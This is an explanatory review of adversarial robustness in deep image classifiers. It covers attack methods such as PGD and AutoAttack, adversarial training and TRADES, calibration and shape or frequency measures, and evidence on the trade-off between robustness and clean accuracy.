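# How adversarial robustness relates to generalisation, calibration and feature reliance in deep networks

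## What is measured when a network is called robust, calibrated or reliant on certain features?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of learned weights, compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. Someone who knows the weights can change the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice and make the network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. *Adversarial robustness* is a network's resistance to such changes. The usual way to achieve it is to alter the training images in the same way while the network learns.

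Networks trained this way often also differ from ordinary ones in their accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs from unfamiliar sources, in how far their confidence can be trusted, and in the kind of visual detail they respond to. Researchers disagree about how firm these links are and what explains them. Part of the disagreement is over terminology. "Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature and "overconfident" has two, so the measures need to be defined first.

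Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes. *Clean accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly when the images are unaltered and come from the same source as the training images.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

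An image x has pixel values between 0 and 1 and a correct class y. A change δ to its pixels is a successful adversarial perturbation if the network assigns x + δ to a class other than y and the size of δ stays within a budget, ε. Researchers mostly measure this size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust networks, sets ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Changes this small should not alter the image's true class.

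A robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε, because the two budgets allow very different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change every value by 8/255 of the brightness range, which gives a total ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under the ℓ2 budget, the attacker can instead change a single value by half the brightness range.

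*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers attack the network and measure the share of images it still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some perturbations that cause errors, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds.

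The best-known attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the subject. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct class. The attack starts from x, or from a random point within the budget, and works out which way to nudge each pixel value to raise the loss. It takes a small step of size α in that direction. If the step has gone over budget, it moves back to the nearest allowed image, and then it repeats:

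$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed perturbations and Π for projection back into S, which under ℓ∞ means clipping each value to within ε of the original. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as a sign that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

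That was too hopeful about PGD as people actually ran it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced its failures to the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. This loss equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so it fails and the image is counted as safe. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can cause this, because it pushes the probabilities to the extremes while leaving every decision the same. Croce and Hein did the reverse with a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were almost all zero. When they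 divided its scores by a constant, PGD worked again and the apparent robustness fell.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10%. It became the standard test because it needs no tuning, so a poorly tuned attack cannot make a defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe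 a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training process. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

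The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for each image. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise this worst-case loss, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the programmer runs a few PGD steps on each batch of images and updates the weights on the perturbed batch as if it were ordinary data. If the true worst-case loss is small, no perturbation in S can make the network misclassify those images, but perturbations outside S still might.

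### Corrupted images and shifted images

A network is also called "robust" if it performs well on average under common image corruptions, which are not chosen to fool a particular network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure this. The benchmark applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial robustness is a different quantity, because it measures performance under the worst tiny change an attacker could choose for that particular network.

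In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unedited photographs from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks on seven such shifts. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two of the seven tests score a network on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. As a result, networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and scores climb steeply once accuracy exceeds the ResNet-50's.

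Two papers that disagree about "out-of-distribution robustness" may also have measured different things. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of 326 networks, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measure out-of-domain robustness on five test sets, three of which consist of restyled images, edge drawings and silhouettes. Under the division that Taori and colleagues use, restyling a photograph makes the shift synthetic.

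Whatever the shift, a raw score on the new images confuses robustness with plain competence. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network that goes from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second wins on shifted images, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. Their solution starts from 78 networks trained in the standard way. They plot each network's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fit a line. The line, β, gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from clean accuracy alone. *Effective robustness* is whatever a network achieves beyond that:

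$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)$$

The line fits the standard networks almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (r² rounds to 1.00), so even a small departure from it is informative. Small departures are less informative on one of the video sets, where r² is 0.83.

Training can give a network positive effective robustness and still lower its accuracy on the new images. Suppose standard networks with 76% clean accuracy get 64% on the new images, and those with 65% get 52%. A special training method lowers a network's clean accuracy from 76% to 65% and its accuracy on the new images from 64% to 57%. Its effective robustness is +5 points, because a standard network with the same clean accuracy gets 52%, but its accuracy on the new images has fallen by 7 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and they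 want an intervention to improve both measures.

Other papers correct for clean accuracy differently. Hesse and colleagues divide the shifted or attacked accuracy by the clean accuracy. This ratio is easy to compute and needs no reference line, but it can differ between two standard networks that are both on the line and so have an effective robustness of zero. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and the later ResNet-50 scores 76.7, where lower is better. When they count only the errors that the corruptions add, the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet disappears.

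### Confidence and calibration

A network turns its scores into probabilities that sum to one, and its *confidence* is the probability of the class it picks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a network perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

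To measure the departure from this ideal they sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

For example, a network might make 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and get 54 right, which is an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.05. It might make another 40 with a confidence of 0.60 and get 26 right, which is an accuracy of 0.65 and again a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Mean confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.80, a difference of only 0.01, because the network is overconfident on the high-confidence predictions and underconfident on the others, and these errors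 mostly cancel in the averages.

The example also shows how much ECE depends on the bins. Putting all 100 predictions into one bin lowers the ECE to 0.01, with no change to the network. Careful researchers therefore check their findings against other scores. For example, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its analysis with several variants of ECE and with the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which need no bins.

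ECE does not distinguish *overconfident* networks, whose mean confidence exceeds their accuracy, from *underconfident* ones, whose mean confidence falls below it. One way to tell them apart is temperature scaling, a correction that Guo and colleagues recommend. It divides all class scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out data, and leaves the network's answers unchanged. The original probabilities were too extreme if the best temperature is above 1 and not extreme enough if it is below 1.

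Some papers use "over-confidence" differently. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), it means the average confidence on wrong predictions, which is better called *confidence on errors*. In the example above, 6 of the errors have confidence 0.95 and 14 have 0.60, so confidence on errors is 0.705. A low value is useful for catching mistakes, but it does not measure calibration. A network that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. Their confidence on errors is 0.95 and 0.60 respectively. A network can therefore lower this number by being less accurate and correspondingly less confident, which matters when comparing networks with unequal clean accuracy.

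Grabinski and colleagues also point out that ECE becomes hard to interpret when accuracy falls below 50%, as it often does under attack. A network that is nearly always wrong can have a low ECE just because its confidence is low, even if it is more confident in its errors than in its few correct answers.

### Frequencies, shapes and textures

Any digital image is a sum of wave patterns, which are stripes of different widths and directions. A pattern's *spatial frequency* is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of light and dark, and high frequencies carry the fine texture and grain. A sharp outline needs both. In an image 32 pixels wide, the finest stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, at 16 cycles per image. The Fourier transform computes how much of each pattern is present, and its inverse rebuilds the image. A low-pass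 filter sets the high-frequency amounts to zero before rebuilding, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies and leaves faint edges and specks.

*Frequency reliance* is how much a network's answers depend on a given band of frequencies. Researchers have three main ways to measure it.

Researchers can filter the test images and see how accuracy changes. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) gradually widens a low-pass filter to let in finer detail and records accuracy at each step. A heavily filtered image looks like nothing in the training set, however, so a network may fail on it simply because it is unfamiliar. Training on filtered images too avoids this problem, but it tests whether a frequency band contains usable information rather than whether an ordinary network uses it. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues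 (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained this way on ImageNet and got above 30% accuracy from low-frequency images that look like blobs of colour, and above 50% from high-frequency remnants that people can barely see, so both bands evidently contain usable information.

The second method adds noise from a single frequency band to the intact image. Yin and colleagues add one wave pattern of fixed strength, record the error rate, and repeat for every pattern. The resulting chart, a Fourier heat map, shows the frequencies at which the network is fragile. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) borrows a technique from research on human vision to measure the range of frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition, and finds that this range is two to four times wider for networks than for people. The results depend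 heavily on the strength of the noise. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used patterns with an ℓ2 norm of 4, eight times the usual ℓ2 budget for attacks, so the heat map describes a network's response to disturbances much larger than adversarial ones. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that halving the size of its perturbations made the measured drops roughly 100 times smaller, and warns against comparing band-pass figures across protocols.

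The third method is to attack the network and examine the perturbation. Yin and colleagues run PGD on each test image, subtract the original from the attacked version, and average the frequency content of the differences over the attacks that succeeded. If most of the perturbation is in fine detail, the network is presumably most sensitive to changes there. They caution that the spectrum depends on how the attack constructs the perturbation. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) is fairly reassuring on this point, since it obtained very similar profiles with other perturbation budgets, with ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞ attacks, and with FGSM as well as PGD. However, all of those attacks follow the gradient, and an attack that does not might produce a different spectrum.

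*Shape bias* measures a related but separate preference, for classifying images by shape rather than texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9% and a standard ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The calculation ignores answers that match neither cue, so a network that names the shape in 30 images, the texture in 70 and something irrelevant in 100 has a shape bias of 30%, the same as a network that names the shape in 30% of images and the texture in the other 70%.

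The images may bias the result. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) argues that they contain far more texture than shape, because the texture fills the background as well as the object. When the background was faded to white and then gradually restored, a ResNet-50's preference for texture increased as the background returned. The measure can still be used to rank networks on the same images, but the absolute percentages are somewhat suspect.

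The term *non-robust feature* links feature reliance to adversarial attacks. It means an input pattern that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Yin and colleagues cite an artificial case in which the position of a single pixel revealed the class of a handwritten digit. A network can learn to rely on that pixel, score well on images that contain it, and fail when the pixel is removed.

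### What a correlation between two properties can mean

Most of the claimed links have the same form: take a set of networks, measure two properties of each, and see whether they go together. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each network's values by its position in the ranking and asks how well the two rankings agree. With n networks, no ties, and d for the difference between a network's two ranks,

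$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. If five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on robust accuracy and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on shape bias, the squared differences sum to 4 and the coefficient is 0.8. The coefficient depends only on order, so the relation need not be linear and one extreme value cannot dominate. It is still imprecise when the set of networks is small. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports a coefficient of −0.67 between robustness and reliance on the band from 7 to 14 cycles per image, with a p-value of 0.033. Those two figures imply a set of about ten networks.

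Even a strong correlation between two properties doesn't explain why they are related. One may cause the other. For example, a network that ignores fine detail may give an attacker less to exploit. Researchers can test this by deliberately changing the first property, keeping everything else about the training fixed, and checking whether the second changes too.

A third factor may also drive both measurements. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, that factor was clean accuracy, and better networks scored higher on both old and new photographs. Adversarial training could be another such factor, since it could raise robust accuracy and lower confidence through unrelated mechanisms.

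Findings can also depend on which networks are studied, the *model pool*. The networks that Croce and colleagues collected were all ResNets or close relatives, and the best of them were trained with variants of PGD adversarial training, so a pattern among them may be specific to that method. The pool can even change the direction of a result. For calibration, Grabinski and colleagues found lower ECE after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, while Hesse and colleagues found a trend towards higher calibration error on ImageNet.

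Or the measurement may have created the link. Multiplying a network's class scores by a thousand does not change its decisions, but it greatly increases the network's confidence and makes the gradients that PGD needs vanish. Across networks that differ only in this constant, overconfidence and PGD-measured robustness would rise together, even though the networks are all equally robust.

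## Does adversarial robustness go with lower accuracy on ordinary images?

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on ordinary (clean) images. This link needs settling before the others because the two kinds of network nearly always differ in clean accuracy, and that difference can distort comparisons of their accuracy on shifted images and their confidence when wrong.

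### How large the gap is

Papers on robust networks tend to report clean and robust accuracy but not what the same network would have scored after standard training. Bunzel (2026) made this comparison in *VanillaBench* for 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The table gives their average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, against the best standard-trained network on record and against standard-trained networks of exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

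| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap at same architecture (networks compared) | Most robust entry: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 (41) | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 (9) | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 (10) | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 (30) | 78.8% / 62.1% |

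The same-architecture figures are the better guide to how much adversarial training lowers accuracy. Where an architecture had no published standard accuracy, Bunzel also tried using the accuracy of a related one, but this seems to have gone wrong on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 entry is listed as 20.2 points below its baseline, which puts the baseline at 95.3%. That is the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. Including the substitutes raises the average CIFAR-100 gap from 14.0 to 17.5 points.

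Even the exact matches are rough comparisons, and they may understate how much accuracy robust networks lose. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks had extra training data. For ImageNet, Bunzel used a public library's original weights for many baselines, although better-trained versions exist. One robust ImageNet network is 0.4 points more accurate than its baseline.

Training the same architecture with and without adversarial examples gives a cleaner comparison. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) did this with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with standard training. With adversarial training it fell as the ℓ∞ budget grew, to 89.6% at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into each batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy by about 5 points but lowered robust accuracy by about 4. On MNIST, a set of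 handwritten digits, adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and reduced it by 2 points at 0.3.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. Hesse and colleagues later found a positive correlation between clean and robust accuracy across 326 networks, so the earlier pattern does not hold in general. The claim that robustness reduces accuracy is therefore best read as a claim about what adversarial training does to a given network.

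### How TRADES adjusts the balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method around the exchange. They start by splitting the robust error, the share of images that a network misclassifies under attack, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error, R_nat, is the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where its answer changes. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy. Its natural error was therefore 15.1% and its boundary error 28.3%, which add up to a robust error of 43.4%.

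Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the training objective. In the form now common, with f(x) for the network's class probabilities, it is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The L term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The KL term penalises any change in the network's output when an attacker perturbs the image, whether or not the original output was right. Mądry and colleagues' objective has only the loss on perturbed images, so it offers no direct way to weigh accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. In TRADES, the programmer sets this balance with β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ.

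A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it further to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5 points, to 81.7%, but raised robust accuracy by only 6, to 50.6%. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range. Robust accuracy was measured with a 20-step PGD attack, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures.

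A curve of robustness against ordinary accuracy describes one architecture, one dataset and one method, so it doesn't establish a general law. More data or a better method might raise both.

### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued that for some tasks no method and no amount of data can avoid the cost. They proved it for an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally likely. Each input has one strongly predictive cue and d weakly predictive ones:

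$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong cue, x₁, is a class label that is correct with probability p. Each weak cue is random noise with variance 1, shifted towards the correct class by a very small amount η.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak cue matches the class only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cues cancels most of the noise, so the sign of the average matches the class about 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak cues to exceed 95% clean accuracy.

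An attacker who can change every cue by up to 0.06 (2η) can shift each weak cue by that much against the correct class. When y is +1, this moves the cue's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, so the weak cues look exactly as they would for the opposite class. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong cue is either +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse it, so a classifier that uses only the strong cue scores 95% with or without the attack.

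The theorem covers every possible classifier between and beyond these two. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%. As clean accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy falls to zero.

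The proof depends on how often the strong cue and the weak cues point to different classes. In clean data they conflict in 5% of inputs, and in those the weak cues are correct. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of all inputs, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of the conflicts and must follow the weak cues in the rest. The attack reverses the weak cues on every input, so conflicts now make up 95% of inputs, and in those the strong cue is correct. Because these inputs look just like the clean conflicts, the classifier still follows the weak cues at least four-fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of them, which is 19% of all inputs.

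To get the general bound, let e_c be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where the cues conflict, and e_a its error rate where they agree. Its clean error is (1 − p)e_c + p·e_a, which is at most δ. Under attack, the cues conflict with probability p instead of 1 − p, and answers that were wrong on clean inputs become correct, so the classifier's accuracy is p·e_c + (1 − p)e_a. Because p is at least one half, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

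The theorem holds for any size of training set, but Tsipras and colleagues designed the task to have a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They also looked for a similar effect in real data by training ordinary linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. When they started with only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label and then added more weakly correlated ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This result is suggestive, but a linear classifier for two digits is very different from a deep network for photographs.

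### Are the classes too close together?

Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example, a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that matches the stripes makes no errors on clean points, but every point lies within ε of the other class, so an attacker can defeat it every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. Robustness unavoidably lowers clean accuracy here because the classes touch.

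In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close real image classes are to each other. For each training image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image from a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The smallest such distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, compared with a usual attack budget of 0.031. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 against the same budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images were slightly larger.

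Yang and colleagues then proved that enough separation between classes makes accuracy and robustness compatible. If any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perturbation of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so choosing the nearest class gives the right answer with or without the attack. On CIFAR-10, r could be 0.106, over three times the perturbation budget. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

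The theorem is sound, but the measurements support that conclusion less than they seem to. The theorem requires a distance between whole classes, including every image that could belong to them, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that very close pairs must at least be rare. That isn't enough, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task would easily pass the same test, even though the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is provably unavoidable in that task. With 10,000 weak cues, even the closest pair of opposite-class inputs in a sample as large as CIFAR-10 would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some cue, and the test requires only 0.12. High-dimensional inputs are nearly always far apart in at least one coordinate, so wide gaps between sampled images cannot rule out an inherent trade-off.

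Yang and colleagues' training experiments are more informative. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of CIFAR-10's training images, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was evidently both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but it generalised less well to new ones. A network with standard training lost only 6 points of clean accuracy between training and test images.

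If poor generalisation causes the lower accuracy, methods that generally improve generalisation should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best TRADES network gained almost 4 points of robust accuracy but hardly any clean accuracy, and remained 9 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network.

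### How too little data can create the cost

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images when data are scarce, even if a perfect classifier exists. This is surprising because the perturbed images have correct labels, and more correct information should help.

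Their example is a linear model with three unknown weights, whose true values are, say, 1, 0 and some third number. The single training point determines only the third weight. Like many learning methods, theirs picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0 and is wrong only about the first. Adding a correctly labelled point that determines the sum of the first two weights, which is 1, makes the method set both to 0.5. The estimate of the first weight improves, but the estimate of the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

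Whether this helps or hurts depends on the inputs. The model's expected squared error is the sum of its squared mistakes, each multiplied by the typical squared size of the matching input. If that size is 1 for the first input and 9 for the second, the extra point raises the error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. This increase disappears once the data determine all three weights. In this account, the drop in accuracy comes from how a learner fills in what the data leave undetermined, and enough data should remove it.

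On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and standard training shrank as they added labelled images. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy somewhat when there were very few images, most clearly on MNIST, but fell behind standard training as the number grew. The two findings may be compatible, since theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, predicts that when perturbations are small, the gap first widens and then closes as data is added. Neither experiment used enough images to show what happens with unlimited data.

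### What more data, pre-training and architecture have done

Extra training images do not need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network first learns from the labelled images and then labels a large unlabelled set. A new network then trains adversarially on both sets. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that robust self-training mostly removes the loss of accuracy in a simple curve-fitting problem, and Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it removes the loss entirely in linear regression without noise.

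On CIFAR-10, standard training gave 95.2% clean accuracy and adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255 gave 87.3%, a gap of 7.9 points. Robust self-training, which added 500,000 unlabelled images, raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy to 91.8% and its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard network that also had the unlabelled images, which is the fair comparison, reached 96.4%, leaving a gap of 4.6 points. For small rotations and shifts, training on perturbed images had not reduced clean accuracy, and self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy a little further.

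According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the accuracy of the best ordinary network rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, the average for robust networks rose from 87.0% to 91.4%. Over these years, some CIFAR-10 networks were trained on synthetic pictures from image generators, and newer architectures replaced older ones on ImageNet. The yearly averages don't show how much each change contributed. Better architectures also make ordinary networks more accurate, so a smaller gap between robust networks and the best ordinary network does not by itself mean that adversarial training now lowers accuracy less.

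*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 networks pre-trained on large image collections to six smaller datasets, using either TRADES or ordinary adversarial training and one of three adaptation procedures, for 1,440 combinations. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, often did best if their pre-training had used labels and a large dataset. Networks with adversarial pre-training did best when computing power for the adaptation was limited, but that advantage grew little with network size. TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training overall, most clearly in large networks. These rankings compare how well robustness carries over to several kinds of perturbation, so they help in choosing a network but don't measure how much clean accuracy it has lost.

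### Is the cost in the data or in the training?

Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people classify images accurately and do not notice perturbations this small, so an accurate and robust classifier already exists. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a network that gave up these non-robust features would lose whatever accuracy they supplied.

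*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the gap to training, specifically to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise. The self-training results support this explanation for at least part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, extra images recovered about 3 of the 7.9 points of lost accuracy, so that part of the loss was not inherent in the task. Still more data or better methods might recover the other 4.6 points, or the loss might be unavoidable when a network gives up fragile patterns. Tsipras and colleagues' bound doesn't settle this, because it depends on p, the accuracy available from cues that an attacker cannot reverse, which nobody knows for photographs. The most robust leaderboard entry for CIFAR-10 suggests that p is at least 75% on that dataset, if AutoAttack's estimate is right.

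## Are adversarially robust networks more accurate on shifted data?

Whether adversarial training helps depends on the shift. Training with small perturbations makes networks clearly more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it does little for corrupted ImageNet images and usually doesn't help on photographs from new sources. Adversarial training also often makes networks depend more on cues, such as the background, that stop being reliable when the data shifts.

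### Common corruptions

Croce and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench on three shifted test sets. CIFAR-10-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of photographs, and CINIC-10 takes its images from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to classify all three sets more accurately. On CIFAR-10-C, robust networks, especially those trained against ℓ2 attacks, also tended to be more accurate than ordinary ones.

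The correlation is hard to interpret, because networks with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too. A larger architecture or extra training data could raise both, along with accuracy on shifted images, even if robustness itself had no effect.

Earlier papers had disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) attributed this to the habit of testing public robust networks without adjusting the perturbation budget used to train them. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 74.6% after standard training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255, so the most robust of these three networks was no better on corrupted images than the standard one.

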